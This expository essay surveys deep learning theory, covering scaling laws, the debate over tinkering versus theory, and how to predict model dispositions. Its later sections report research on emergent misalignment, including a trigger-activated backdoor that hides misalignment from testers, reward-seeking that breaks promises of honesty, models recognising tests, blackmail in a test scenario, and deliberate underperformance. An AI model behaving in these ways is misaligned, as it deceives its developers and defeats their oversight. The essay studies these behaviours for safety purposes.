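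### The loss of a larger model

Scaling laws are the predictions that developers use most. A common form is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and researchers fit all five constants to models they have already trained. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published such a fit in 2022, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, it gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Halving the term for size takes about 7.7 times as many weights.

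Hoffmann's group used this fit, which came from models of up to about 16 billion weights, to conclude that DeepMind's 280-billion-weight model was too large for its training data. They then tested this prediction by training a model a quarter of the size on more data, using the same amount of computation, and the smaller model did better.

Fitting a curve is different from deriving its exponents. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the DeepMind data from the published graphs and fitted the same formula. They got 0.35 for α, close to the original value, but 0.37 for β instead of 0.28. With a theory that derived the exponents, researchers could have determined which value of β was right.

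One of several candidate theories predicts a network's loss from how often each skill is needed. It assumes that a task needs many separate skills, that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1 + a), and that a network with N weights learns a number of skills proportional to N, starting with the most common. The loss from the skills it lacks is then roughly proportional to 1/N^a. With a = 0.5, a network four times as large has half as much of this loss.

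Another theory derives the exponent from the geometry of the data. If the data lie on a surface with d dimensions, a network needs about 2^d times as many pieces to cover the surface twice as finely, so the exponent is proportional to 1/d. Both theories predict a power law, so the shape of the curve can't show which is correct. The exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can reliably derive them in advance for realistic models, although there has been some recent progress.

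A fitted law also applies only to one way of building and training a model, and events in 2026 tested how much this matters. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of OpenAI's base models, which are language models that have been pretrained but not trained further. The losses are given as log-perplexity, the average loss per token.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. From 2022 to early 2026, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year, equivalent to a fall in perplexity of about 2% a year. From February 2026 it fell 7.1 times as fast, by about 0.156 a year, or about 14% a year in perplexity.

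Standard scaling laws suggest that the loss will fall by less each year if a developer keeps the same methods and multiplies size and data by a constant factor annually. Under those conditions, the part of the loss above E shrinks by a roughly constant proportion. If that part starts at 0.4 and falls by a fifth each year, the first three yearly drops are 0.08, 0.064 and 0.051. For the drops to become seven times as large, either the models must have grown much faster than before or the constants must have changed.

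OpenAI's chart can't separate these causes, because it plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see loss plotted against the computation used in training. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that both happened. According to gw, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of computing power at once. This fits with *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, where Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the measure had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

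How the models split text into tokens may also distort the comparison. OpenAI adopted a larger token vocabulary with GPT-4o in 2024. A larger vocabulary usually means longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart understates some of the earlier progress and the ratio of 7.1 is too high. But a change in 2024 could not have caused the break in 2026.

Separate evidence suggests that new methods can shift the curve a long way. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They measured performance on benchmarks because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different data. Better data reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better models and training methods reduced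 it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a developer who relied on a 2019 curve would have overestimated the computation needed in 2025 by a factor of about 44.

A scaling law therefore predicts well what a developer will get from a larger version of the same model, but it doesn't predict when someone will find a better model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models too, and describes loss as a tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Forecasting which particular abilities it will have is much harder.

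### Finite networks as approximations to infinite ones

Kernel theory and μP both rest on infinitely wide networks, which nobody can build. Theorists who use them rely on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, the belief that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a weather model approximates continuous air with a grid. A finer grid is more accurate but takes more computation. Likewise, finite size should usually make a network worse, and developers accept this to save data, memory and computation.

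The hypothesis would be false if being finite gave networks a general benefit that nothing else could provide. The learning rate may be an example. As it approaches zero, training follows a smooth path, yet in some settings networks generalise well only with large learning rates. However, a central flow, which is a smooth path with a penalty on sharpness, can reproduce much of the effect of large steps. If the penalty also reproduces the better generalisation, large steps are not the only way to get it. The hypothesis is hard to refute because a counterexample has to rule out every such substitute.

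The hypothesis is also imprecise, because a network can have more than one infinite version. If width grows while the amount of data stays fixed, the network eventually fits every example perfectly, and the scaling law for model size disappears. Theorists who study scaling laws therefore let size and data grow together, and the result can depend on the ratio between them. Theorists can also take depth to infinity in two ways, and transformers scaled one way learn different solutions from those scaled the other way. A theorist has to know which infinite network a particular network approximates before using the hypothesis to make predictions about it.

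## The argument that success is not understood even in hindsight

Theorists can now predict how the best learning rate changes with width, but they can't tell a developer which new technique to try next. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside pointed to similar gaps in a 2022 essay on machine learning for people who work on AI safety. They asked why residual connections work and why it helps to augment data with fractals, a method Hendrycks had introduced the year before as PixMix. They took the lack of a good answer to either question as a reason to do research with less theory and more experiment.

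### From two questions to a research strategy

Their argument has four steps:

1. Researchers found the methods of deep learning mostly by tinkering.
2. The methods are often not obvious even after they have succeeded. In mathematics, by contrast, a trained reader can usually see from a proof why a theorem holds.
3. If people can't explain a success afterwards, they will find it even harder to foresee which proposals will succeed.
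4. Researchers should therefore rely on clear metrics, quick experiments and track records more than on theory.

Hendrycks and Woodside advise dropping a project that is plainly unrealistic. Otherwise, if it has no results yet, they would trust the researcher's record, with some allowance for younger people. They think running an experiment is nearly always faster than reasoning about its outcome, because so few ideas help.

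They also warn that many observations in the field don't last. For example, training networks to predict pixel values used to work noticeably better with absolute error than with squared error, but more recently it has not. A theory that explained the old difference would explain something that no longer happens. They allow some exceptions, such as the consistent gains from making transformers larger.

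Hendrycks and Woodside claim that engineers often have no explanation for why a method works, even in hindsight. Many people hold the weaker view that tinkering comes first, but an explanation follows and can guide the next design. The late explanations of batch normalisation support this weaker view, but they don't show that methods often remain unexplained.

"Obvious" is also a higher standard than "understood". The Millennium Bridge may well have swayed because walkers reduced its damping without falling into step, but that explanation is not obvious. A better test of understanding is whether an explanation survives attempts to refute it.

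### Reasoned guesses and blind trials

Tinkering can mean changing parts at random or testing a carefully reasoned guess. Kaiming He and colleagues came closer to testing a reasoned guess, if their paper reflects the order of their thinking. They began with the copying construction and designed a block that made copying easy. Muon also came with a derivation, and Hendrycks and his co-designers chose fractals because of an idea about structural complexity. Noam Shazeer's comparison of gated units was closer to a plain search.

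Having a reason to expect a technique to work doesn't guarantee that the reason is right. Ioffe and Szegedy proposed batch normalisation to reduce internal covariate shift, and the method remained in use after that explanation was challenged. Adam likewise remained in use after its convergence proof was found to be flawed. A mistaken theory can still lead researchers to a useful method.

We can't measure how much reasoning helps without knowing how many well-reasoned ideas failed, and researchers seldom publish those. Hendrycks and Woodside describe the best researchers as people who develop good taste and then run many experiments, which leaves room for judgement. Their claim about tinkering is right in the sense that researchers used experiments to decide which ideas to keep, but at least some researchers had reasons for trying those ideas.

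### When an explanation is worth having

A technique can have many explanations and still be poorly understood. To show how easy it is to come up with an explanation, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, invented a deliberately absurd one. They rounded the weights of some networks and counted the prime numbers among them. The count tracked test performance in published examples of double descent and of grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but does well on new data only much later. A developer who believed this theory might try to control the number of primes in a network, which would not help.

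Jeffares and van der Schaar call this a narrow ad hoc hypothesis, one that fits the observation it was made for but has no reliable consequences elsewhere. They prefer broad explanatory theories, which also apply outside the original setting. Detail alone is not enough either, because a full record of every activation, gradient and weight update accounts exactly for everything a network does without showing anyone how to build a better one.

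The explanations for the two techniques that Hendrycks and Woodside mention do differently by this standard. De and Smith's explanation of why normalisation helps residual networks led to a prediction that their experiments confirmed. The appeal to structural complexity has not led to a comparable confirmed prediction, and it is slightly weakened because ordinary photographs also helped.

Several partial explanations can also be true together, because "why do residual connections work?" covers several questions. One is why extra layers raise a plain network's training error, and another is why a trained residual network still works after a block is removed. But no theory predicts the size of the improvement that He and colleagues measured on ImageNet. Residual connections are partly understood, whereas arguably nobody understands fractal augmentation or gated units even in hindsight.

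Jeffares and van der Schaar also ask which phenomena deserve an explanation. They think researchers treat too many curiosities as puzzles to solve for their own sake. Their examples are double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains a small subnetwork that, if trained alone, could perform as well as the full network. By June 2025, the three papers that introduced these topics had 7,272 citations between them.

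Double descent, grokking and winning subnetworks have little practical importance. Suitable regularisation normally removes double descent, and grokking appears mainly on small algorithmic datasets. The original method for finding a winning subnetwork starts by training the full network, which removes most of the saving. Jeffares and van der Schaar still value such cases as tests of broader theories. Double descent, for example, led theorists to re-examine the trade-off between underfitting and overfitting. Residual connections easily meet the two researchers' standard of practical relevance, because developers use them in almost every large model.

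One objection is that nobody can know in advance which explanations will be useful. Jeffares and van der Schaar answer that an estimate of future usefulness can be noisy without being random, and that funding bodies already depend on such estimates.

### Foresight without explanation

Researchers can sometimes predict a result that they can't explain even afterward. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a scaling law that gave a correct prediction, although they could not derive its exponents. Nguyen observes that improvements from scaling have become more predictable, while finding good explanations remains a separate and less certain task. Conversely, evolutionary theory explains the diversity of species but doesn't predict which species will appear next.

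Hendrycks and Woodside, however, ask whether a proposed project will have much impact. A scaling law helps little with that question, because it describes what happens when a developer scales up an existing method.

Some of the evidence offered for this argument suggests that experts judge research poorly. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. If both had chosen at random, the figure would have been 77.5%, so expert judgement removed only about a quarter of the disagreement expected from chance. The reviewers were also judging finished results, and untested ideas are presumably harder to judge. But the experiment measured agreement, not accuracy, and two good committees will often disagree if many papers are about equally good.

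Track records predict success somewhat better. Hendrycks and Woodside studied researchers who published their first lead-author paper at a major conference in 2015. The logarithms of the citations to their 2016–2017 papers and to their 2018–2020 papers had a correlation of 0.55, so the first accounts for about 30% of the variation in the second. Reputation may explain part of this correlation, since early success brings funding, strong students and readers. Hendrycks and Woodside also observe that most of the leading researchers from before deep learning did not remain leaders after it arrived. Track records are therefore least reliable when a field's methods change, which is when foresight would be most valuable.

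Experiments can also mislead if few ideas help. Suppose 10 ideas out of 1,000 are real improvements, and a test passes 80% of the real improvements and 5% of the useless ideas. Then 8 good ideas and about 50 useless ones will pass, so only about one in seven of the ideas that pass is a real improvement. If the test is repeated independently with the same error rates, about 72% of the ideas that pass both times are real improvements.

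Even a crude theory would help. If it ruled out half the useless ideas before testing, the share of real improvements among ideas that pass a single test would rise from one in seven to about one in four. Repeated tests are also less independent than assumed here. Nguyen cites evidence that comparisons between methods depend heavily on hyperparameters, and that small changes in which benchmark tasks are chosen can reorder the ranking. The low success rate that Hendrycks and Woodside emphasise is a good reason to run many experiments, but it also makes theory more valuable for filtering out bad ideas.

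### Alchemy and the steam engine

The best-known public argument about whether deep learning is understood began at NIPS in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht won an award for an older paper. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become "alchemy". Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports that he credited alchemists with real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine. But they also believed they could turn base metals into gold, and scientists later had to dismantle their theories. Rahimi did not want health care and public debate to depend on systems built on alchemy.

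Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, replied the next day that the comparison was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that engineering almost always comes before theory. The telescope came before the theory of optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He wrote that theorists naturally study simple things and take up a complicated one only when it becomes important in practice.

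LeCun also thought that attitudes like Rahimi's did harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, even though the networks often worked. He compared favoring methods with better theory to searching for lost keys under a street light because the light is better there. He said that attacking the field for its lack of theory was "like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot or Helmholtz".

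Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their language suggested. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that the problem was one of teaching, not theory, and agreed that alchemical methods speed up progress. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems so that newcomers could learn in small steps what experts know by intuition. LeCun agreed that these would be useful, but he doubted that simple theorems specific to neural networks exist. By comparison, there is no general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity, even though the equations are known.

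In 2018, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed better research habits, including deleting parts of an algorithm to see what breaks, according to Quartz's *Google's engineers say that "magic spells" are ruining AI research*. Many of the most informative experiments on residual connections and normalisation have worked this way. Publishing incentives discourage such experiments, however. Csaba Szepesvári of DeepMind complained that a paper is more likely to be published if its algorithm beats a benchmark than if it helps explain how the software works.

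LeCun's history suggests that explanations come late rather than never. Hendrycks and Woodside themselves date the steam engine to 1695 and thermodynamics to 1824, a gap of 129 years. Residual networks are only eleven years old. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) says that cryptography was also like alchemy until Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman gave it a theory. But a theory eventually arrived in all these cases, so they can't show how often one never does.

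### What the failure of earlier theory shows

Hendrycks and Woodside point to the history of computer vision. In the 1980s many able researchers treated vision as applied mathematics and worked on geometry, probabilistic models and optimisation. Networks that learned from data later did much better. This shows that people failed to design a vision system from mathematical principles, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can explain a trained system.

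The failure of deep learning theory was narrower than it may seem. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), the term in 2016 mainly meant trying to derive generalisation bounds from the complexity of a class of networks. The random-label experiment ended optimism about that approach, but it did not rule out explanations that take the data into account.

In the comments on that post, Dmitry Vaintrob compares the field to physics before the Second World War, when each theory explained only a fragment of what was needed to predict the sun's fate. Later physicists built a successful account from such fragments. The post's author replies that physicists of that period already knew what the sun was made of, where its energy came from, and how the mass, brightness and temperature of stars were related. Deep learning theory has relationships of the last kind, such as scaling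 laws, but it has only rudimentary ideas about how gradient descent produces capable systems, the counterpart of the sun's energy source.

Simon and colleagues reply to several common doubts about deep learning theory. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They answer that today's networks are recent and easy to experiment on, that many more people now study them, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. Another doubt is that language models are too complicated. They answer that a theory of one component can be useful before anyone has a theory of the whole. Their examples include rules for scaling hyperparameters and methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data.

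Others object that low-level theory misses what matters, which is how a model behaves. Simon and colleagues propose studying networks at three levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. Their own theory is the physics. The biology is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the features and algorithms inside a trained network. The psychology covers a model's abilities, personality and goals. Hendrycks is sceptical of mechanistic interpretability too, as he argues in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

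*Quick Paper Review* (2026), which shares an author with the post on the death of the older theory, accepts that some theory will emerge but doubts that it will be broad or useful. It criticizes theorists for mostly recovering facts already known from experiments. Its main exception is hyperparameter scaling, but it argues that developers could have found those rules by experiment or from toy models. The deep learning engineers its author spoke to had not found academic theory useful for language models.

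That criticism is strongest against the claim that theory already helps practice, and weaker against the predictions of curvature and training paths, which theorists derived without fitting them to the training runs they described. The reviewer soon became somewhat more favourable after reading more of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks, and explained why in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*.

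Another response is that researchers need a theory of data rather than networks, but Simon and colleagues want both. The reviewer similarly argues in the comments on *Quick Paper Review* that the learner must matter too, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of data.

### Rogers's objection and Woodside's answer

Morgan Rogers replied to the 2022 essay that its two questions are the kind that researchers should build theory to answer. In Rogers's view, the purpose is to understand a technique well enough to notice risks that the benchmarks don't measure, or to be confident that there are none, rather than to improve performance. Rogers also objected that relying on metrics reduces AI safety to a search for good measures of safe behaviour.

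Woodside answered that mathematical theory has done little to improve the abilities of deep learning systems, and so is unlikely to make them safe. He conceded that a usable theory would give firmer guarantees than trial and error. He also accepted that anyone who thinks repeated engineering can never ensure safety should work on theory, however poor its record, though he didn't share that belief.

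Rogers thought the record showed instead that theory had shaped machine learning for decades, and that learned systems replaced older ones because they performed better. A developer who wanted an understandable system might therefore have to give up some performance. Rogers added that theorists had often worked out attacks on image classifiers before anyone tried them on real systems.

Woodside's inference from performance to safety has a gap. When developers want better performance and can quickly run an experiment, they can look at the result instead of relying on theory. Theory's main practical successes have come where experiments take a lot of compute, as with setting the learning rate of a very large model. Its poor record may therefore partly reflect how well experiments work when the goal is easy to measure. How far testing can replace understanding depends on which failures tests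 can reveal. Rogers still needs evidence that a useful theory is possible, since needing one doesn't make it easier to find.

### If AI makes the discoveries

Simon and colleagues also consider the objection that theorists needn't bother because AI will understand itself before people do. They reply that theory is already useful, and that breakthroughs are more likely to come from experts working with AI than from AI alone. They add that people who oversee AI systems will need an explanation they can understand, unless they trust the systems to oversee themselves.

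*Quick Paper Review* finds this the weakest of their replies. The prediction that experts will remain involved is open to doubt because, as Nguyen notes, AI systems can already solve research-level mathematics problems. But the point about oversight depends much less on forecasts. If an AI produced a correct theory that no person could understand, developers might use it to build better networks, but the people overseeing them would still have to take the theory on trust.

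AI could also widen the gap between discovery and explanation. A system that proposes changes, tests them and keeps whatever improves a score does much of what Hendrycks and Woodside advise, but faster. Suppose researchers now find ten useful techniques a year and explain five of them. If AI multiplied discoveries by ten but only doubled explanations, the number left unexplained each year would rise from five to 90.

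The same systems could narrow the gap if developers used them to look for explanations. Removing one component at a time and measuring the effect is repetitive and well suited to automation. But Hendrycks and Woodside argue that machine learning advances fastest towards goals with clear metrics, and there is no standard metric for the quality of an explanation. One candidate is the accuracy of predictions made before an experiment is run, since a program can check it without judging whether the explanation sounds convincing.

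### Observations that would change the argument

A forecasting contest would directly test the pessimism about foresight. The organisers could collect 100 untried changes to a standard language model and ask entrants to predict how much each would alter the loss at full scale. Theorists would calculate their answers, experienced developers would use their judgement, and a third group would train small models. Hendrycks and Woodside's advice would look mistaken if the theorists won, and their preference for experiments would look right if the third group won easily. If the developers did no better than chance, there would be less reason to trust track records.

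Simon and colleagues write that predicting the exponents before fitting them would be a decisive test of any theory of scaling laws. A theorist would calculate an exponent from measurements of the data, the architecture and the optimiser, and only then train the models. Success across several realistic settings would be hard for a sceptic to dismiss. Simon and colleagues expect theorists to solve this and nine other open problems within the next decade, so repeated failure by the mid-2030s would count against their optimism. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* asks for either a clear new insight that sets a theory apart from the older approaches or interesting empirical results.

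Woodside would have reason to reconsider if theorists found a serious failure that extensive testing had missed and used their theory to prevent it. Rogers's case would weaken if engineers kept finding such failures first by experiment. LeCun's defence of tinkering would be less convincing if progress stalled until someone supplied an explanation. If a narrow explanation of grokking led to a better way of training large models, it would be a counterexample to Jeffares and van der Schaar's advice about which explanations to pursue.

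## Predicting and controlling model behaviour without a theory

Before training a model, a developer wants to know how low its average loss will be, what it will be able to do, and how it will tend to behave. The loss is fairly predictable, but particular abilities are much less so. Tendencies such as honesty are the hardest to predict, and they matter a great deal for safety.

### From average loss to honesty

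Hoogland observes in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (2025) that scaling laws predict a model's score on one benchmark much less reliably than its loss. One reason is that the loss is an average over tokens. If one token in a thousand involves long division, the loss on those tokens can fall from 3 to 1 while the average falls by only 0.002. Many tasks also need several correct steps in a row, so a small, smooth improvement in each step can look like a sudden new ability. A model that gets each of ten steps right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems, compared with about 35% at 90% per step and 60% at 95%.

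A disposition is what a model tends to do when it could do something else. The training loss is even less informative about dispositions, because two models can behave identically on all the training data and differently elsewhere. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a game-playing agent that received a reward for collecting a coin. The agent learned to run to the right, where the coin usually was, instead of looking for the coin. Its score during training could not distinguish between these two behaviours.

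Tests of dispositions are also harder to interpret than tests of ability. A correct solution to a hard equation shows that a model can solve it, but a truthful answer in a test may mean either that the model is honest or that it recognised the test.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known failure to predict how a model would tend to behave is emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 and later described in Nature. A model is misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions. Betley's group fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

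The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. These included claims that AI should enslave humans, as well as dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The 20% figure depends on the choice of questions, so it does not estimate how often the model would give misaligned answers in ordinary use.

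Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone was not enough, and the intentions implied by the assistant's answers seem to have mattered. Another model was fine-tuned on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. It gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and almost none without it, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found little wrong.

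Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI offered an explanation afterwards, in 2025. They examined the fine-tuned models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can often recognise. One feature was most active on text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. In their account, a language model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and fine-tuning on insecure code shifts it towards the bad ones. They also found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely undo the change.

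That does not explain why training changes the model's whole character when it could change only its code. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied this by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice. They could produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise changes in its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training led to a more general solution, in which the model gave bad answers on other subjects too. This solution was easier to reach, fitted the data better for a given size of weight change and was less sensitive to disturbance. Similarly, the two-weight model settled on the smallest weights that fit its example.

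These explanations are better than most in deep learning because researchers tested them by intervening in the models. But none would have let a developer calculate beforehand that a dataset would produce misaligned answers 20% of the time rather than 2%.

Removing bad examples from the training data often fails to remove the bad dispositions they seem to cause. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been fine-tuned on example responses from a teacher model. They looked at three unwanted traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For the last two, they found small sets of prompts where deleting the prompts and their responses left the trait in place, but keeping the prompts and taking the responses from a different teacher removed it. The rest of the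 data evidently still produced the trait, and the new responses counteracted it. Engels and Nanda consider seven hypotheses for why filtering fails, but they still can't say which properties of the data produce the traits.

### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

Reinforcement learning is another source of unplanned dispositions. The model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer wants the model to learn to do the task well, but it could also learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. Both strategies earn the same score whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

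Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second strategy reward-seeking. They define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on what it believes the grader rewards. "Belief" here means information that the model learned in training and that affects its answers.

To measure this, the researchers fine-tune two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then get the same coding task, which the model can finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. If the model ignores the grader, its behaviour should not shift towards whatever the documents say the grader rewards. The researchers put the preferences in training documents because a capable model may recognise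 a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised such a test and wrote the code in the style that users were said to prefer.

They applied the method to checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. The table gives the share of cases in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference (percentage points) |
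|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The differences are more informative than the separate rates, because both sets of documents discuss honesty at length and both reduced promise-breaking well below its original level at the early checkpoint.

Across 14 coding tests, the late checkpoints also followed the grader's supposed preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, more than the early ones did. When the documents described a disagreement between two other authorities, such as users and leadership, the effect changed comparatively little or not at all. Training had therefore increased sensitivity to the grader in particular, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat on tests for a higher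 score shifted by 86 points.

This is a measurement, and a careful one, but it doesn't explain how much training of what kind will make a model seek reward.

### How training could select dispositions

The simplest explanation is selection. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a pattern of thinking becomes more common to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes training to reinforce it. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts show some trait, those attempts earn an average reward of a, and the others earn b. If training reweights the attempts in proportion to reward, the new share is

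p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

With p = 0.1, a = 0.8 and b = 0.4, the share rises from 10% to 18% in one round and to 78% after five. Real training updates are more complicated, but the formula shows how a trait can spread without anyone asking for it.

The variety of training tasks may determine which trait becomes strongest. Suppose training has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every pattern that earned a reward in it. A narrow habit works in only one type of task, while reward-seeking works in all of them but starts out 1,000 times weaker. If all the tasks are of one type, both patterns double 20 times, so reward-seeking stays 1,000 times weaker. If the same 20 rounds are split evenly among ten types, each narrow habit grows by a factor of 4 and reward-seeking by a factor of about a million. Reward-seeking then ends up about 260 times stronger than any of the habits.

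*Physics of RL* reports a toy model in which more varied training could make reward-seeking dominant even when it was rarer at the start. The amount of variety needed followed a power law.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a formal framework for such arguments in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Their Trait Selection Decomposition separates and quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. If the prediction is right, varying training tasks to make models more generally useful, as developers do, also encourages reward-seeking.

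The prediction agrees with the o3 results, but those were published five months earlier. A stricter test would be to forecast the rate of a trait in a new model and then train it. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, shows why such a test is needed. It applied Højmark's method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too uniform, but that is easy to suggest after seeing the result. A mature theory would predict how much training is needed before the effect should begin.

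Selection also acts only on traits a model already shows at least occasionally. A theory of selection therefore needs another theory, or a measurement, of how often each trait appears before selection begins.

### Assurance from limited ability

Developers can't wait for any of this before deciding whether to release a model. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because it thought the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It put less weight on their safeguards or alignment training. METR thought the evidence in Anthropic's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and it wasn't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

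The reasoning works because the risk is a product:

risk = chance that the model attempts serious harm × chance that the attempt succeeds

If an attempt would succeed at most once in 10,000 times, the risk is at most one in 10,000 whatever the model's disposition, so the developer can reach this conclusion without a theory of honesty. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable. If half of all attempts would succeed, keeping the risk that low requires the model to make an attempt in at most one of 5,000 cases, and the developer has to know something about its disposition to tell whether attempts are that rare.

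Showing by testing alone that a model rarely fails takes many tests. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 5,000 therefore takes about 15,000 tests. The tests must also resemble real use, and the model must not behave differently because it recognises them. For example, 15,000 tests of Betley's triggered model would have missed the problem if none had included the trigger.

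Estimates of ability have a similar weakness, because a model might deliberately do badly. For now this is probably a smaller problem than measuring honesty, since evaluators can train a model on a task to bring out its ability.

### Interpretability and the single residual stream

Researchers can also look for a disposition inside the model, as Wang's group did. Such methods often depend on residual connections. An ordinary transformer keeps a single running sum for each token, so a researcher who reads that sum at one point can see everything the later layers will receive about the token, except what attention brings in from other tokens. The researcher can also split the sum into its terms to see what each layer contributed.

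Hyper-connections, which carry several streams side by side, complicate this. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and don't transfer directly. Mixing between the streams changes the multiplier r_j · w_k, which combines layer j's read weights with layer k's write weights, to

r_j · H_{j−1} … H_{k+1} w_k

where the H matrices are the mixing matrices of the layers in between. Suppose a layer writes only to the first of two streams, and one mixing step moves a tenth of each stream into the other. A later layer that reads only the second stream then receives a tenth of that output. A tool that watches one stream would misjudge where the information went. In mHC, DeepSeek's version of the design, the weights also change from token to token, so the routes do too.

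Peng and colleagues trained an mHC language model with 781 million weights and four streams to see how it divides information. At each layer they set two streams to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They then restored one of the two and calculated

recovery = 1 − (change with one stream restored / change with both removed)

After both streams 0 and 2 were removed, restoring either one recovered most of the loss (81% for stream 0 and 75% for stream 2), so the two largely duplicate each other. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 recovered 82% but restoring stream 1 recovered only 67%, although their contents looked fairly similar. Similar contents therefore don't guarantee that one stream can replace another, and a researcher has to intervene on the streams to find out.

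The model was weak, passing the researchers' knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so the pattern may not hold in larger models. Other multi-stream models do differ. Zhao and colleagues found fairly distinct streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, found that a search model's streams stayed very similar at every depth when they all served the same objectives. When the researchers assigned some streams to matching words and others to matching meanings, the two groups diverged in the final layers and search results improved. If developers can give streams separate functions this way, several streams might eventually be easier to interpret than one.

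Researchers can work around the broken assumption. Peng's group recorded the mixing matrices for each input and held them fixed, which lets the contributions of the layers be added up again. But someone has to rebuild and recheck the tools. Developers adopted several streams because they lower the loss, which does not measure how easily people can inspect a model.

### Whether control needs a theory

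Hoogland uses the history of the steam engine to argue for theory. In 1817 a boiler explosion on a steamboat at Norwich killed ten people. A House of Commons committee recommended wrought iron instead of cast iron, safety valves, and pressure tests. It also asked for research into how engines behaved at higher pressures and temperatures, and thermodynamics followed within a few decades. Hoogland compares today's safety evaluations to the pressure tests and thinks AI now needs the research too.

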